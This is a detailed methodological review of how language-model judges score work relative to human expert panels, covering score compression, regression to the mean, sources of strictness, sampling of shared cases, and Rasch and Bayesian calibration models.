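The clearest example is OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, which the University of Cambridge (2026) announced in May. The OpRaise team, led from Cambridge, collected 761 psychology essays from 125 students at three English universities. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked them out of 100. The reference was each essay's official mark from its university's examiners, after moderation.

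On average, all three models marked essays several points below the official mark when that mark was 75, and several points above it when it was 50. The average difference disappeared at official marks between the upper 50s and the low 60s, depending on the university. The spread of the models' marks was also only 47% to 82% as wide as the examiners'.

A judge that compresses the range of scores can look strict in one class and lenient in another, even when the judge and its instructions stay the same. Suppose a judge agrees with the examiners at 60 but halves every difference from 60, so that an 80 becomes a 70 and a 50 becomes a 55. If the examiners' average for a class is 68, the judge's average is 64 and it looks strict by four points. If the examiners' average is 54, the judge's average is 57 and it looks lenient by three.

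OpRaise tried to correct the bias by changing the instructions, testing 27 versions for each model. Some versions described the expected distribution of marks, and some also told the model explicitly to counteract the bias. The bias persisted even with the best instructions for each model. Combining the three models didn't remove it either, because they all erred in the same direction.

The compression was even more severe in the bioscience essays. According to Kay and colleagues' statistical model, ChatGPT would mark an essay about 16 points higher than human markers who gave it 50, and about 13 points lower than human markers who gave it 80. Two essays that the human markers placed 30 points apart would therefore get roughly 66 and 67 from ChatGPT.

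### How much of this is regression to the mean

Part of this pattern is regression to the mean, which would appear with any second marker, human or machine. A single mark reflects both the quality of an essay and some luck, such as a marker in a good mood. Essays with very high marks have had good luck more often than bad, so another marker will tend to score them lower, and will tend to score essays with very low marks higher for the same reason.

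It probably inflates Kay and colleagues' figures, because they used only one human marker per essay and selected essays to cover a wide range of marks. It explains less of the OpRaise result. A second group of examiners would also disagree most about the extreme essays, but there is no reason to expect their marks to be much closer together than the first group's.

Sunkavalli tested the explanation directly. On the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 points below them for the strongest fifth. Each of these essays had only one human score, so regression to the mean could explain much of the difference. The English essays each had two human scores, so Sunkavalli could sort them by the first rater's score and compare the judges with the second rater, whose errors did not affect the sorting.

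On two of the four English tasks, all eleven judges were still stricter with better essays. On a third task, the pattern disappeared. On the fourth, which asked for long narratives, the judges were typically strictest with the weakest essays. Compression is therefore real on some tasks, but a team can't assume that its own judge compresses scores.

It also matters whose scores define strong and weak work. For example, a panel might give four answers a 2 and four others a 4. The judge agrees on three answers in each group but gives the remaining 2 a 4 and the remaining 4 a 2. The judge's overall offset is zero, and its scores are as spread out as the panel's.

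- Sorted by the panel's scores, the judge averages 2.5 on the weak answers and 3.5 on the strong ones, so it looks lenient with weak work and strict with strong work.
- Sorted by the judge's own scores, the answers it gave a 2 have a panel average of 2.5, and those it gave a 4 have a panel average of 3.5. Now it looks strict with weak work and lenient with strong work.

The air traffic study sorted the outputs by the judge's ratings and found the judge strictest on the outputs it rated lowest. The same judge could produce both this result and the OpRaise result, even though they seem opposite.

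### Is there a typical direction?

Counting results would give a misleading answer to how often judges are stricter. In Sunkavalli's study alone, the judge was stricter than the human reference in 55 of 56 comparisons (12 on the Brazilian essays and 44 on the English tasks). But all 56 comparisons share one researcher's instructions, one hosting platform and one kind of work. Kay and colleagues also studied essays, but their judges were mostly lenient.

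Some comparisons are too small to show much about whether judges are stricter or more lenient than humans. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for the Polish board that hears appeals over public contracts. The exam included writing a judgment on a case. The official committee marked the models' work, and GPT-4o marked it on eight criteria taken from the committee's documents. None of the models passed the written part, and GPT-4o's assessments often diverged from the committee's. That is a good reason not to use GPT-4o's marks to decide who passes, but three models and one written case are too few to establish how strict it is with legal writing in general.

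The published studies are not a random sample of judges or tasks. Researchers tend to use models they can easily access and work that already has human scores, which favours student essays. They may also be more likely to publish a large gap than a small one. A percentage calculated from these studies would therefore not be a good estimate of how often judges are stricter than human graders.

They do support the more limited expectation that a judge that compresses the range of scores will tend to look strict on a strong set of cases and lenient on a weak one. The hospital result fits this, since the panels rated most of the diagnoses fairly highly. Many of the English essay results do not, because the judges were strict on average even though Sunkavalli had chosen essays from across the range of human scores.

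An offset from another study is also not a safe substitute for measuring one, even when the model is the same. Llama 3.3 was slightly generous in the Brazilian results, but on the first English task it scored more than a quarter of the range too low.

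## Why a judge can be stricter than the panel

A judge can score a point below its panel because it lacks a fact the panel had, or because it follows the written instructions more closely than the panel did. In the second case, the judge may not need correcting. The offset is the same either way, so finding the cause takes another test, usually one that changes a single part of the information or instructions given to the judge or the panel and then rescores the same cases.

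Six main explanations could account for a judge being stricter than the panel. Several can apply at once, and the evidence is much better for some than for others. Randomness in the judge's output is an unlikely explanation. When Sunkavalli lowered the temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its words) to zero, none of the 11 judges' averages moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

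### The judge has less information

Like the hospital judges, a judge that has only a reference answer often can't recognise a good answer that the reference doesn't mention and tends to mark it down.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, tested this on factual questions. A dataset's labels marked 26 answers wrong because they didn't match the listed references, but human annotators judged them correct. Judges that had only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Judges that had facts retrieved from outside gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

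This is direct evidence that missing information can make a judge strict. The effect is smaller over a whole dataset, because these 26 answers are ones where the references had already failed. Still, across 624 answers, a judge that made yes-or-no decisions from the references wrongly rejected 66 and wrongly accepted only 5.

Feng and colleagues then built a grader that accepts an answer if it matches a reference and otherwise consults a note based on Wikipedia. In a test on new answers, three judges that had only the references marked correct ones 0.16 to 0.20 below full marks on average, while the new grader marked them 0.08 below. It gave wrong answers about as much credit as the most lenient of the three judges did. Some of the improvement may come from having the grader fill in a fixed form instead of choosing a score freely.

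The test can also run in reverse, with information withheld from the humans, as the hospital study did with its re-score panel. The study's result suggests that the information gap explains at most part of the judges' offset.

Missing information can also make a judge lenient. Rouillard and colleagues describe a stroke diagnosis that the panel rated as dangerous because the patient was young, and younger stroke patients need different care. The judges did not have the patient's age, and at least one rated the diagnosis three or more points safer than the panel.

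### The judge reads too literally

When a correct answer leaves out a detail, an expert may fill it in without noticing, while a judge may count the omission as an error.

The extreme case is a program that accepts only the reference's exact wording. In a pilot by Feng and colleagues, such a program rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepted any answer that contained the reference, reduced wrongful rejections to 19 but accepted two wrong answers.

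Language models are far more flexible than that, but they may still penalize an answer for being less detailed than the reference. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, had GPT-4o answer questions about South Korean fire-safety rules and then judge its own answers against the fire agency's official ones. Two of the researchers also rated the answers. The judge passed 62% of the answers, while the humans passed 72%. In 10.8% of all cases the judge rejected an answer the humans accepted, and in only 0.9% it accepted one they rejected.

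One question was whether any part of an open-air vehicle ramp could go without fire detectors. The official answer was that the ramp might be exempt as a place open to outside air, and that the person should consult the local fire station. GPT-4o's answer listed eight kinds of exempt place, including that one. The humans accepted this answer, but the judge didn't. The judge's verdict is defensible because a list of eight exemptions doesn't tell the person asking which one covers a ramp.

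Chae and colleagues explain the judge's strictness in two ways. In one passage they say it rejected answers that were correct but underspecified, and in another that it mostly rejected answers with more detail than a brief official answer. Both would fit a judge that favors answers about as detailed as the official one. But the judge returned only a 1 or a 0, so there is no written reasoning to check. It was also instructed to accept an answer only if it was "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", so it may have just been following instructions when it rejected thin answers. And the human raters were not legal specialists, so they could have been too generous.

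The judge was clearly stricter than these two experts, but literal reading is only a plausible explanation. A better test would take answers that the experts accepted and the judge rejected, and add the missing detail without changing anything else. If the judge's scores rise much more than the experts' scores, the judge was penalising the omission. Telling the judge to be more forgiving is easier but less conclusive, because it could also raise the scores of wrong answers.

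Counting doubtful verdicts as fails can also make a judge stricter. Some of the judges that Feng and colleagues tried could reply that they were unable to judge an answer, and between 79% and 89% of the answers that received this reply were correct.

### The experts are generous

Experts may give credit for a sound approach that ends in a wrong conclusion. They may make allowances for a student who had only an hour or a doctor who had no scan, or let a good overall impression raise the score for a weak part. If the written instructions mention none of this, a judge that follows them will grade more strictly than the experts.

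This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence, and some of it suggests the opposite. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tested judges on people's mathematical reasoning, examined several cases where the judge and the experts disagreed. The experts required the steps in the rubric, while the judge gave credit to solutions that looked plausible or reached the right conclusion. In two cases the judge identified the student's key error but still scored the solution too high.

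The result was similar on the Polish legal exam. Karp and colleagues report that the judge and the official committee scored style and language about the same, but the judge was more generous on legal substance and largely overlooked the weaknesses the committee had listed.

There is some evidence that overall impressions affect human scores. A rater shows halo when their scores for separate qualities, such as organisation and grammar, move together more than the work justifies. On two sets of English essays, Sunkavalli found that the more affected of the two human raters showed at least as much halo as any judge. But halo can lower scores as easily as raise them, so it isn't evidence that human raters are generous. Sunkavalli ran this comparison after seeing the main results and considers the question unresolved.

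To test for generosity, experts can score the same work twice, some weeks apart, first as they normally would and then strictly by the written criteria. If their scores drop towards the judge's, part of the offset was generosity. Testing for allowances for working conditions requires experts to score similar work without knowing who produced it. The hospital panels reviewed the ward's diagnosis and the AI model's in separate steps, so they could have made allowances for busy doctors that they didn't make for a model. If they did, the judges' offset should be larger on the ward's diagnoses than on the models'.

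### The reference is wrong

A judge that relies on a wrong reference will penalise correct answers. It will also reward wrong answers that match the reference, but these are usually rarer, because an answer can be wrong in many ways and would have to repeat the reference's mistake to match it.

For the factual questions, Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers the dataset labels wrong are actually correct, while only about 4% of those it labels right are actually wrong. The 30% includes cases where the reference was only incomplete, but some references were out of date, and a judge that relied on them scored a correct answer zero.

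Whether a wrong reference also creates an offset between the judge and the panel depends on who wrote the reference. In that study, the references came with the dataset and the annotators looked up the facts themselves, so their verdicts could differ from the references. If a panel writes the reference and then scores by it, the panel and the judge may mark down the same correct answer by the same amount, leaving no offset. An offset then appears only if the panel credits an answer that its own reference excludes.

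The hospital panels wrote their own references, so the errors suggested by the 20 disputed cases don't show that wrong references made the judges score lower than the panels.

A panel can also misread an answer even when its reference is right. In one case from Rouillard and colleagues, a panel gave a diagnosis a poor safety score for leaving out tuberculosis, although tuberculosis was on the list. This mistake made the judges look lenient.

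A team can look for wrong references by sending the cases with the largest disagreements to specialists, who work out their own answers without seeing the reference. The team can then correct the references and rerun the judge. The specialists should also get some cases on which the judge and panel agreed, because disputed cases alone would probably exaggerate how often the references are wrong.

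### The judge uses the scale unevenly

A judge that compresses its scores, as OpRaise's did with university essays, will be strict on average if most of the work is strong. Regression to the mean exaggerates this pattern.

Suppose two human raters' scores have the same average and spread and a correlation of 0.7, which is within the range for the English essays in Sunkavalli's study. If the first rater scores a group of essays 10 points above average, the second will score them only about 7 points above average. The second rater therefore looks about 3 points too strict on these essays, and about 3 points too lenient on essays that the first scored 10 points below average, even though both raters have the same standards and use the scale in the same way.

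A judge in the second rater's place would look uneven for the same reason. If it also compressed its scores, the naive comparison would add the two effects. Sunkavalli therefore treats the Brazilian results as an upper limit on how uneven the judges were.

Sorting the English essays by one rater's scores and measuring the judges against the other rater avoids the problem. In the example, the second rater averages 7 points above the mean on the top group. A judge with the same standards would too, so the gap between them would be zero and any remaining trend comes from the judge.

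In the table, a negative slope means that the judges became stricter as the essays got better.

| Essay set | Result across the 11 judges | Median slope, in points | Scoring range, in points | Slope as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All stricter with better essays | −0.72 | 5 | −14% |
| 2 | No such pattern | – | – | – |
| 7 | All stricter with better essays | −3.28 | 12 | −27% |
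| 8 (long narratives) | Typically stricter with weaker essays | +2.04 | 25 | +8% |

A team that wants to run this check on its own material needs two independent human scores for at least some of the cases.

A simple equation gives the effect of compression on the average offset. If a judge agrees with the panel at some score c and keeps only a fraction b of every difference from it, then

offset = −(1 − b) × (panel's mean − c)

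This lets us check whether compression could explain the hospital result. Suppose the judges halved every difference, so that b is 0.5. An offset of −1 would then require the panel's mean to be 2 points above c. The panels' averages were at most 3.7, so c would be 1.7 or lower on a scale that starts at 1, and the judges would be stricter than the panel on nearly everything. Compression can't be the whole explanation unless it was much stronger than that.

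This may still partly explain why the judges were stricter. Rouillard and colleagues report that the judges rarely gave a 5 and that their scores for the differential diagnosis varied less than the panels'.

### Pass-or-fail judging

As with the judges of programming feedback, whether a pass-or-fail judge is strict or lenient overall depends on how many of the answers are good. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the equation. Let t be the true pass rate, meaning the share of answers that the panel would pass. Sensitivity, q1, is the share of those answers that the judge also passes. Specificity, q0, is the share of the panel's fails that the judge also fails. The judge's expected pass rate is then

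judged rate = t × q1 + (1 − t) × (1 − q0)

The first term counts good answers that the judge passes, and the second counts bad answers that it passes by mistake.

Suppose a judge fails 10% of correct answers and passes 30% of incorrect ones, so q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.7. If 500 of 1,000 answers are correct, the judge passes 450 of those and 150 of the incorrect ones, for a total of 600, and looks lenient by ten percentage points. If 900 are correct, it passes 810 of those and 30 of the incorrect ones, for a total of 840, and looks strict by six percentage points.

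| True pass rate | Judged pass rate | Offset, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | +22 |
| 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 |

The judge crosses from lenient to strict where its two kinds of error cancel out, which happens when

t = (1 − q0) / ((1 − q0) + (1 − q1))

Here that is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. The crossing point depends only on the ratio of the two error rates, so a very accurate judge and a poor one can share it. Real judges' crossing points are very far apart:

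| Judge | Correct answers it fails | Incorrect answers it passes | Strict when the true pass rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10% | 30% | 75% |
| Fire-safety answers, Chae and colleagues | 15% | 3% | 18% |
| Factual answers, yes-or-no judge with references only, Feng and colleagues | 20% | 3% | 12% |
| Feedback on student programs, typical judge, AICET | 4% | 75% | 95% |

The fire-safety judge would be strict on almost any set of answers worth testing, while the programming judge would be lenient on almost any.

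The equation also implies that the judge's scores can understate a model's improvement. If a model improves from 50% correct to 90%, the judge in the example reports a rise from 60% to 84%, so a 40-point gain appears as 24 points. The judge also goes from lenient to strict, even though it treats any given answer the same way throughout.

The arithmetic is certain, but it assumes that the error rates stay the same from one set of answers to another. This assumption needs checking because on harder questions, fewer answers are correct and the judge may also make more mistakes. A team can check it by calculating both error rates separately for the easy and hard cases in its overlap set. If the rates are similar across the two groups, the team can solve the equation for t to estimate the true pass rate from the judged one.

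### Should the panel or the judge set the standard?

Correcting an offset makes sense only if the panel's standard is the one people want, and none of the statistics can settle that.

There are good reasons to defer to the panel when the judge is stricter. Specialists answer for their decisions in a way that a model doesn't, and they often know more about the case than the judge does. If an exam board chose its pass mark with human examiners in mind, a stricter judge would effectively raise the pass mark without anyone having decided to. Many uses of calibration also don't require the panel to be right. For example, a hospital that wants to know how its specialists would have scored 2,734 diagnoses can calibrate the judge to them.

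A panel may not have a single standard. On the German law exams in *BenGER*, the highest and lowest reviewers of the same solution were 23.9 raw points apart on average. The judge's average was only 0.01 points below the reviewers' mean, but many individual reviewers would have given quite different scores from that mean. Replacing one reviewer with another could change the judge's offset from the panel's mean by several points, even if the judge stayed the same.

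A judge's agreement with experts can't show who is right either. In *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models respond to people in crisis, three licensed clinicians and a group of three judges assessed whether responses met a set of criteria. The judges agreed with the individual clinicians more (kappa 0.73) than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.64). The researchers rightly don't conclude that the judges were more expert. The judges' verdict was a majority vote, which smooths out individual quirks, and a rater with few quirks will agree fairly well with everyone, even if all three clinicians share the same mistake.

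Strictness can also be useful. Among diagnoses that the original panels had rated as dangerous, Rouillard and colleagues counted how often another rater gave a safety score at least three points higher. The judges did so for 4.2% of these diagnoses, and the re-score panel for 16.7%. The second figure comes from very few diagnoses, and a rater who scores everything lower will automatically make fewer errors of this kind. Still, a hospital that uses the judge to decide which diagnoses a doctor should check may have reason to keep the strict scores, because some extra checking does less harm than a missed danger.

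The right response depends on the cause. If the panel scored higher because it had the patient's record, its scores are better informed and the judge's scores should move towards them. If the reference was wrong, moving towards the panel may repeat the error, so the reference needs correcting first. Generosity is harder to correct for because it is partly a question of values. For example, rewarding a struggling student's sound method may be appropriate for a teacher but not for a licensing board.

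If there are written criteria, a team can use a blind test to examine some of the disagreement. The team takes cases where the judge and panel differ by a point or more, hides who gave which score, and asks other specialists which score fits the criteria better. If the specialists mostly choose the panel's scores, there is a good reason to calibrate. If they mostly choose the judge's, adding a point to every score would bring the judge closer to the panel but further from the criteria.

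## Choosing the shared cases and measuring each rater's strictness

An offset measured on the overlap set is useful only if it also holds for work that no expert has scored. Whether it holds depends on how a team picks the cases, what it shows the experts and the judge, and how many cases and experts it can afford.

### Drawing the cases

The safest set of shared cases is a random sample of the work that the results will cover. If a team plans to report average scores for 5,000 answers from ten systems, it should sample from those 5,000 answers rather than from an older pilot that the experts have already marked.

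A plain random sample can leave some systems with very few cases. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the work into groups and drawing a set number of cases at random from each. Each system under test should be its own group, because a system with no panel scores gets a correction measured on other systems' work. This happened to four of the ten models in the hospital study. It also helps to group by the judge's raw score, since very low scores may be both rare and the most important.

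Sending the panel the cases that look most doubtful finds errors efficiently but can distort the offset. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the hospital study, did this for 161 of its 300 cases. Cases with low judge scores include many that the judge happened to score too harshly, so selecting them makes the judge look stricter than it is. Selecting cases with low panel scores makes it look less strict than it is.

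Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are disputed, and a team has the panel score 50 of them and 50 of the rest:

| Group | Answers in total | Answers the panel scored | Offset | Answers each scored one stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 100 | 50 | −2.0 | 2 |
| Ordinary | 900 | 50 | −0.5 | 18 |

The simple average over the 100 scored answers is −1.25, nearly twice the true offset. The team corrects this by weighting each scored answer by the number of answers it represents, which gives 0.1 × (−2.0) + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.65.

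Weighting works only if every answer could have been selected and the team knows each answer's probability of selection. If the panel had scored only disputed answers, weighting could not be used to estimate the offset on the other 900 answers.

### Giving both sides the same task

In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), clinicians and a group of three judges scored the same 72 cases on the same five scales. The judges saw the cases under random labels and in shuffled order. Shuffling is worth doing for human raters too, because their strictness can drift over time (*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, 2026). If the experts marked all of one system's work first, drift would look like a difference between systems.

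In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) ran a mock Thai bar exam in which 42 law students and practitioners and eight language models each answered three questions. They copied the models' answers into the same kind of booklet the other candidates used and did not tell the examiners that any models had taken part.

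Three examiners and 26 judges then scored 15 of the answers from 0 to 10. Every rater had the same four documents: the question, the official grading rules, a reference answer and the candidate's answer. No rater saw another's score. An expert who knows that the judge gave a 3 may score closer to 3, which would make the offset look smaller than it is.

The documents a rater is given can change its strictness. With the grading rules, GPT-5.4 Pro scored within 0.14 points of two of the three examiners. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues withheld the rules, its average rose by 0.87 points.

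A team may still want its panel to see everything, such as a patient's full record, because that makes a better reference. The team can then have the panel score some cases twice, first with only the judge's documents and then with everything, to see how much the extra information changes the scores.

### How many cases

For each case, take the judge's score minus the panel's. The offset is the average of these paired differences, and its standard error, the typical size of its sampling error, is

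standard error = standard deviation of the differences / √(number of cases)

A standard deviation of 1.1 points is realistic on a five-point scale, since the hospital study's figures ran from about 1.0 to 1.4. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way:

| Cases | Standard error of the offset | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.20 | ±0.4 |
| 100 | 0.11 | ±0.2 |
| 300 | 0.06 | ±0.1 |

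Thirty cases are plenty to detect an offset of a full point, but too few to detect one of 0.2. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases. Weighting also increases the standard error. In the example with disputed answers, it would be 0.14 instead of 0.11, because 50 ordinary answers have to represent 900.

Comparing systems takes far more cases than estimating the overall offset. If 300 cases are split equally among ten systems, the standard error is 0.20 for each system's offset and 0.28 for the difference between two systems' offsets. The team would know the judge's overall strictness well but could easily miss that it was half a point harsher on one system than on another. Correcting individual scores and testing the correction on held-out cases may require even more cases.

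Scoring the same cases repeatedly is a poor substitute for adding more cases. Suppose the true difference between judge and panel varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 1.0, and randomness in the judge's output has a standard deviation of 0.45. The combined standard deviation is about 1.1. If the judge scores 30 cases ten times each, the repeats remove nearly all of the randomness, but the standard error of the mean difference falls only from 0.20 to 0.18. An analyst who treated the 300 scores as 300 cases would report a standard error of 0.06, a third of the correct value.

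Sunkavalli found the same limit with real essays. One or two scores per essay were enough to make a judge's results reproducible, but collecting more did not bring the results closer to the human scores. To estimate the uncertainty correctly, Sunkavalli resampled whole essays, keeping all the scores for each essay together.

### A tolerance that hides the offset

Several experts' scores for one case do not count as separate cases. In *MedCaseAgent*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a system that writes reports on rare diseases from clinical notes. They checked their judge against 30 clinician assessments, with three clinicians reviewing each of ten patients. If the three differences between judge and clinician for each patient had a correlation of 0.5, the 30 assessments would be equivalent to about 15 independent ones.

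Chu and colleagues counted the judge and a clinician as agreeing when their scores differed by no more than two points on a ten-point scale. By this rule, the judge and clinician agreed on 23 to 26 of the 30 assessments, depending on the criterion. But a judge that always scored exactly two points below the clinician, or always two points above, would agree on all 30.

The study's other statistics suggest that this judge's offset was small. For factual accuracy, the correlation was 0.76 and the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement was 0.74, and the two figures were as close for the other graded criteria. A large offset would have made the intraclass correlation much lower than the correlation. If the 0.76 is a Pearson correlation, the offset was probably no more than about a quarter of the standard deviation of the scores. The study did not publish the two averages, which would have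 shown the offset directly.

The judge and the clinicians also agreed on all 30 checks for invented content, because both passed every report. This agreement doesn't show how strict the judge would be with a report that did contain invented content.

### The panel is a measuring instrument too

An expert's scores reflect both the expert's own strictness and random error caused by, for example, lapses of attention. Averaging over many cases removes most of the random error but not the strictness.

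Random error limits how well any judge can correlate with the panel. Suppose that two equally reliable experts' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Even a judge that knew the true quality of every case would then reach a correlation of only √0.5, or 0.71, with either expert. Averaging three such experts raises the reliability of the reference from 0.5 to

3 × 0.5 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75

and the ceiling to √0.75, or 0.87. A judge with a correlation of 0.68 may therefore be close to the best result one expert's scores allow. The same arithmetic explains how a judge can correlate better with the experts than they do with one another.

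With only one expert, more cases cannot show whether the judge is strict or the expert is lenient. Yet small panels are common. Of the 49 studies covered by *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 21 used one to four human evaluators and 13 used none.

Panels can combine their scores by averaging them or by discussing each case until they agree. Discussion can catch a misreading that averaging would leave in the score. But it produces only one score per case, so the team can't calculate how much the experts disagreed, and a confident member may sway the others. If each expert records a score before the discussion, the team can measure disagreement and still catch misreadings.

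### Three examiners and a missing citation

The Thai study shows how much the choice of experts can matter. These offsets are calculated from its 15 answers, for the three judges that Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined most closely:

| Judge | Against examiner A | Against examiner B | Against examiner C | Against the mean of the three | Against the median of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
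| Claude 4.6 Opus | +1.27 | −0.40 | −0.37 | +0.17 | −0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.47 | −0.20 | −0.17 | +0.37 | +0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | +1.53 | −0.13 | −0.10 | +0.43 | +0.13 |

All three judges would look lenient by more than a point if compared with examiner A alone, but slightly strict if compared with only B or only C. Whether Claude looks strict or lenient even depends on whether the same three scores are combined by mean or median.

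With so few answers, most of these offsets are indistinguishable from zero. Claude's differences from examiner B have a standard deviation of 1.1, which gives a standard error of 0.28 if the 15 answers are treated as independent, but they came from only five candidates.

Most of the gap between examiner A's scores and the others' comes from three answers. Each reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the question, and the grading rules don't specify how many points to deduct for that omission. Examiner A treated the omission as fatal and gave the answers 1, 1 and 2, while B and C gave them between 6 and 8. Akarajaradwong and colleagues regard both readings as consistent with the rules.

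These three answers also account for most of the examiners' apparent unreliability. Excluding them from the 15 answers raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.36 to 0.73 for the examiners and from 0.77 to 0.79 for the three judges.

The 0.77 does not show that the judges applied the right standard. Of the 26 judges, 22 averaged 5 or more on the disputed answers, and only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to examiner A's scores. Choosing the judge that agrees best with the panel's average will tend to favor B and C's reading, because they outnumber A two to one.

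The three examiners' averages have a standard deviation of about 0.95, so choosing three different examiners could easily move the panel's average by half a point (0.95 / √3 is 0.55). This estimate is rough because it comes from only three people. Reducing this source of error requires more examiners, however many answers each one grades.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Subtracting averages works when every rater scores the same cases, but experts often divide the work. In the first round of the Thai exam, examiner A marked everyone's answer to the first question, B the second and C the third. The human candidates averaged 3.86, 4.45 and 3.73. Those averages alone don't show whether the first question was harder than the second or examiner A was stricter than B. The 15 answers that all three examiners scored allow a direct comparison of their strictness.

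The many-facet Rasch model uses such links to separate strictness from difficulty. John Linacre introduced it in 1989 for human examiners, extending earlier work by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. For two neighbouring scores, k − 1 and k, the model is

log(chance of k / chance of k − 1) = quality − criterion difficulty − rater strictness − threshold for k

- Quality is how good the piece of work is.
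- Criterion difficulty is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, whoever does the scoring.
- Rater strictness is how reluctant this rater is to give the higher score.
- The threshold is how hard it is to move from k − 1 to k. The step from 4 to 5 may be much harder than the step from 2 to 3.

The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds, in units called logits. Suppose an answer has a quality of 1.0, the criterion's difficulty is 0.2 and the threshold for a 4 is 0.3. For a rater with a strictness of zero, the right-hand side is 0.5. The odds of a 4 over a 3 are then e^0.5, or 1.65 to 1, so when this rater gives either a 3 or a 4, it is a 4 62% of the time. For a rater with a strictness of 1.0, the right-hand side is −0.5 and the share of 4s falls to 38%.

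The analyst models the judge as one more rater with its own strictness. Adding the same amount to every quality and every strictness would leave the predictions unchanged, so the analyst has to choose a zero point. If the panel's strictness is set to zero, the judge's figure shows how much stricter or more lenient it is than the panel. Sunkavalli used the human scores as the zero point, and switching to the judges' average did not change the order of the judges.

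Whether a high severity estimate means a stricter grader depends on what a high score means. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at values estimated from human raters, then estimated only the models' severity and thresholds. All nine models were less "severe" than the median human. A high score on this scale means more hateful, so the less severe raters flagged comments more readily.

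The model assumes that the scores reflect one underlying quality, that a rater is equally strict on every case and criterion, and that raters do not influence each other. When these assumptions fail, some scores differ greatly from the model's predictions. If every rater has scored every case, the model ranks the raters in the same order as their average scores, so a team with only one criterion gains little from using it.

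### A Bayesian regression for graders

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose estimating the judge's strictness and the quality of the systems under test in a single regression. In its simple form, each score depends on a hidden continuous value:

hidden value = baseline + grader effect + system effect

A series of cutpoints divides the hidden scale into the scores that graders can give. If the value falls between the third and fourth cutpoints, for instance, the most natural score is 4. Graders sometimes give a neighbouring score because of random variation. The regression estimates the cutpoints along with the effects.

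Suppose the human grader has a 50% chance of giving an answer at least a 4, and the judge's effect is one unit lower on the hidden scale. The judge's odds of giving at least a 4 are then e^−1, or about 0.37 to 1, which is a 27% chance. The units of the hidden scale are hard to interpret by themselves. Dubois and colleagues suggest simulating scores from the fitted model to see the size of the effect in points.

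The method is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the scores. It gives each effect a range, called a credible interval. If the model and prior are right, the effect has a 95% chance of lying inside a 95% credible interval. Because the regression estimates all the effects together, uncertainty about the judge's strictness can carry over into the comparison of the systems.

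Analysts can add terms to the statistical model to account for a judge favouring a particular system, such as one from its own maker, or for graders differing in strictness from question to question. With several humans and several judges, a hierarchical version estimates an average strictness for each group and pulls each grader's estimate towards their group's average, which helps when some graders have scored only a few cases.

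The fitted model can also show how much disagreement comes from strictness. In one example by Dubois and colleagues, Krippendorff's alpha between the graders was below zero. When they removed each grader's average strictness from the model and simulated the scores again, alpha rose substantially.

All of their examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how well it describes real judges. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the 2026 conference version, also uses only simulated data in its examples, but it focuses more on correcting the biases that the regression identifies.

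On an overlap set, the simplest version of the model treats differences in quality between cases as noise because it has no term for the individual case. This loses the advantage of having both raters score the same work, and adding a term for each case fixes it. The published priors for the cutpoints suit a ten-point scale and need adjusting for a five-point scale, where they imply, before any data are seen, that roughly three-quarters of all scores are 5s.

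With terms for cases and criteria, the regression becomes very similar to the Rasch model. The two differ more in how their users respond to a bad fit. As Sachdeva and Boudol explain, Rasch analysts treat a bad fit as a fault in the questions or the raters and revise those, while a regression analyst would usually add another term. The regression is more convenient for deciding whether a judge needs correcting, but the Rasch approach is more useful to a team that can still change its rubric.

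### When one strictness figure misleads

Both models can summarize a judge's strictness as a single number, but sometimes that number fits hardly any of the judge's scores. In the Thai study, Claude 4.6 Opus scored answers an average of 1.27 points higher than examiner A did. The average gap was 4.67 points on the three disputed answers and 0.42 on the other 12. Subtracting 1.27 from every score would therefore correct too little on the disputed answers and too much on the rest.

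Strictness can also vary between criteria. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated a separate strictness for each of their nine models on each of the ten questions. Of the 90 resulting adjustments to the models' overall strictness, 30 were statistically significant, far more than chance would produce. The models were more willing to call a comment hate speech than their overall strictness predicted, but generally less willing to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Their strictness also depended on which group a comment was about.

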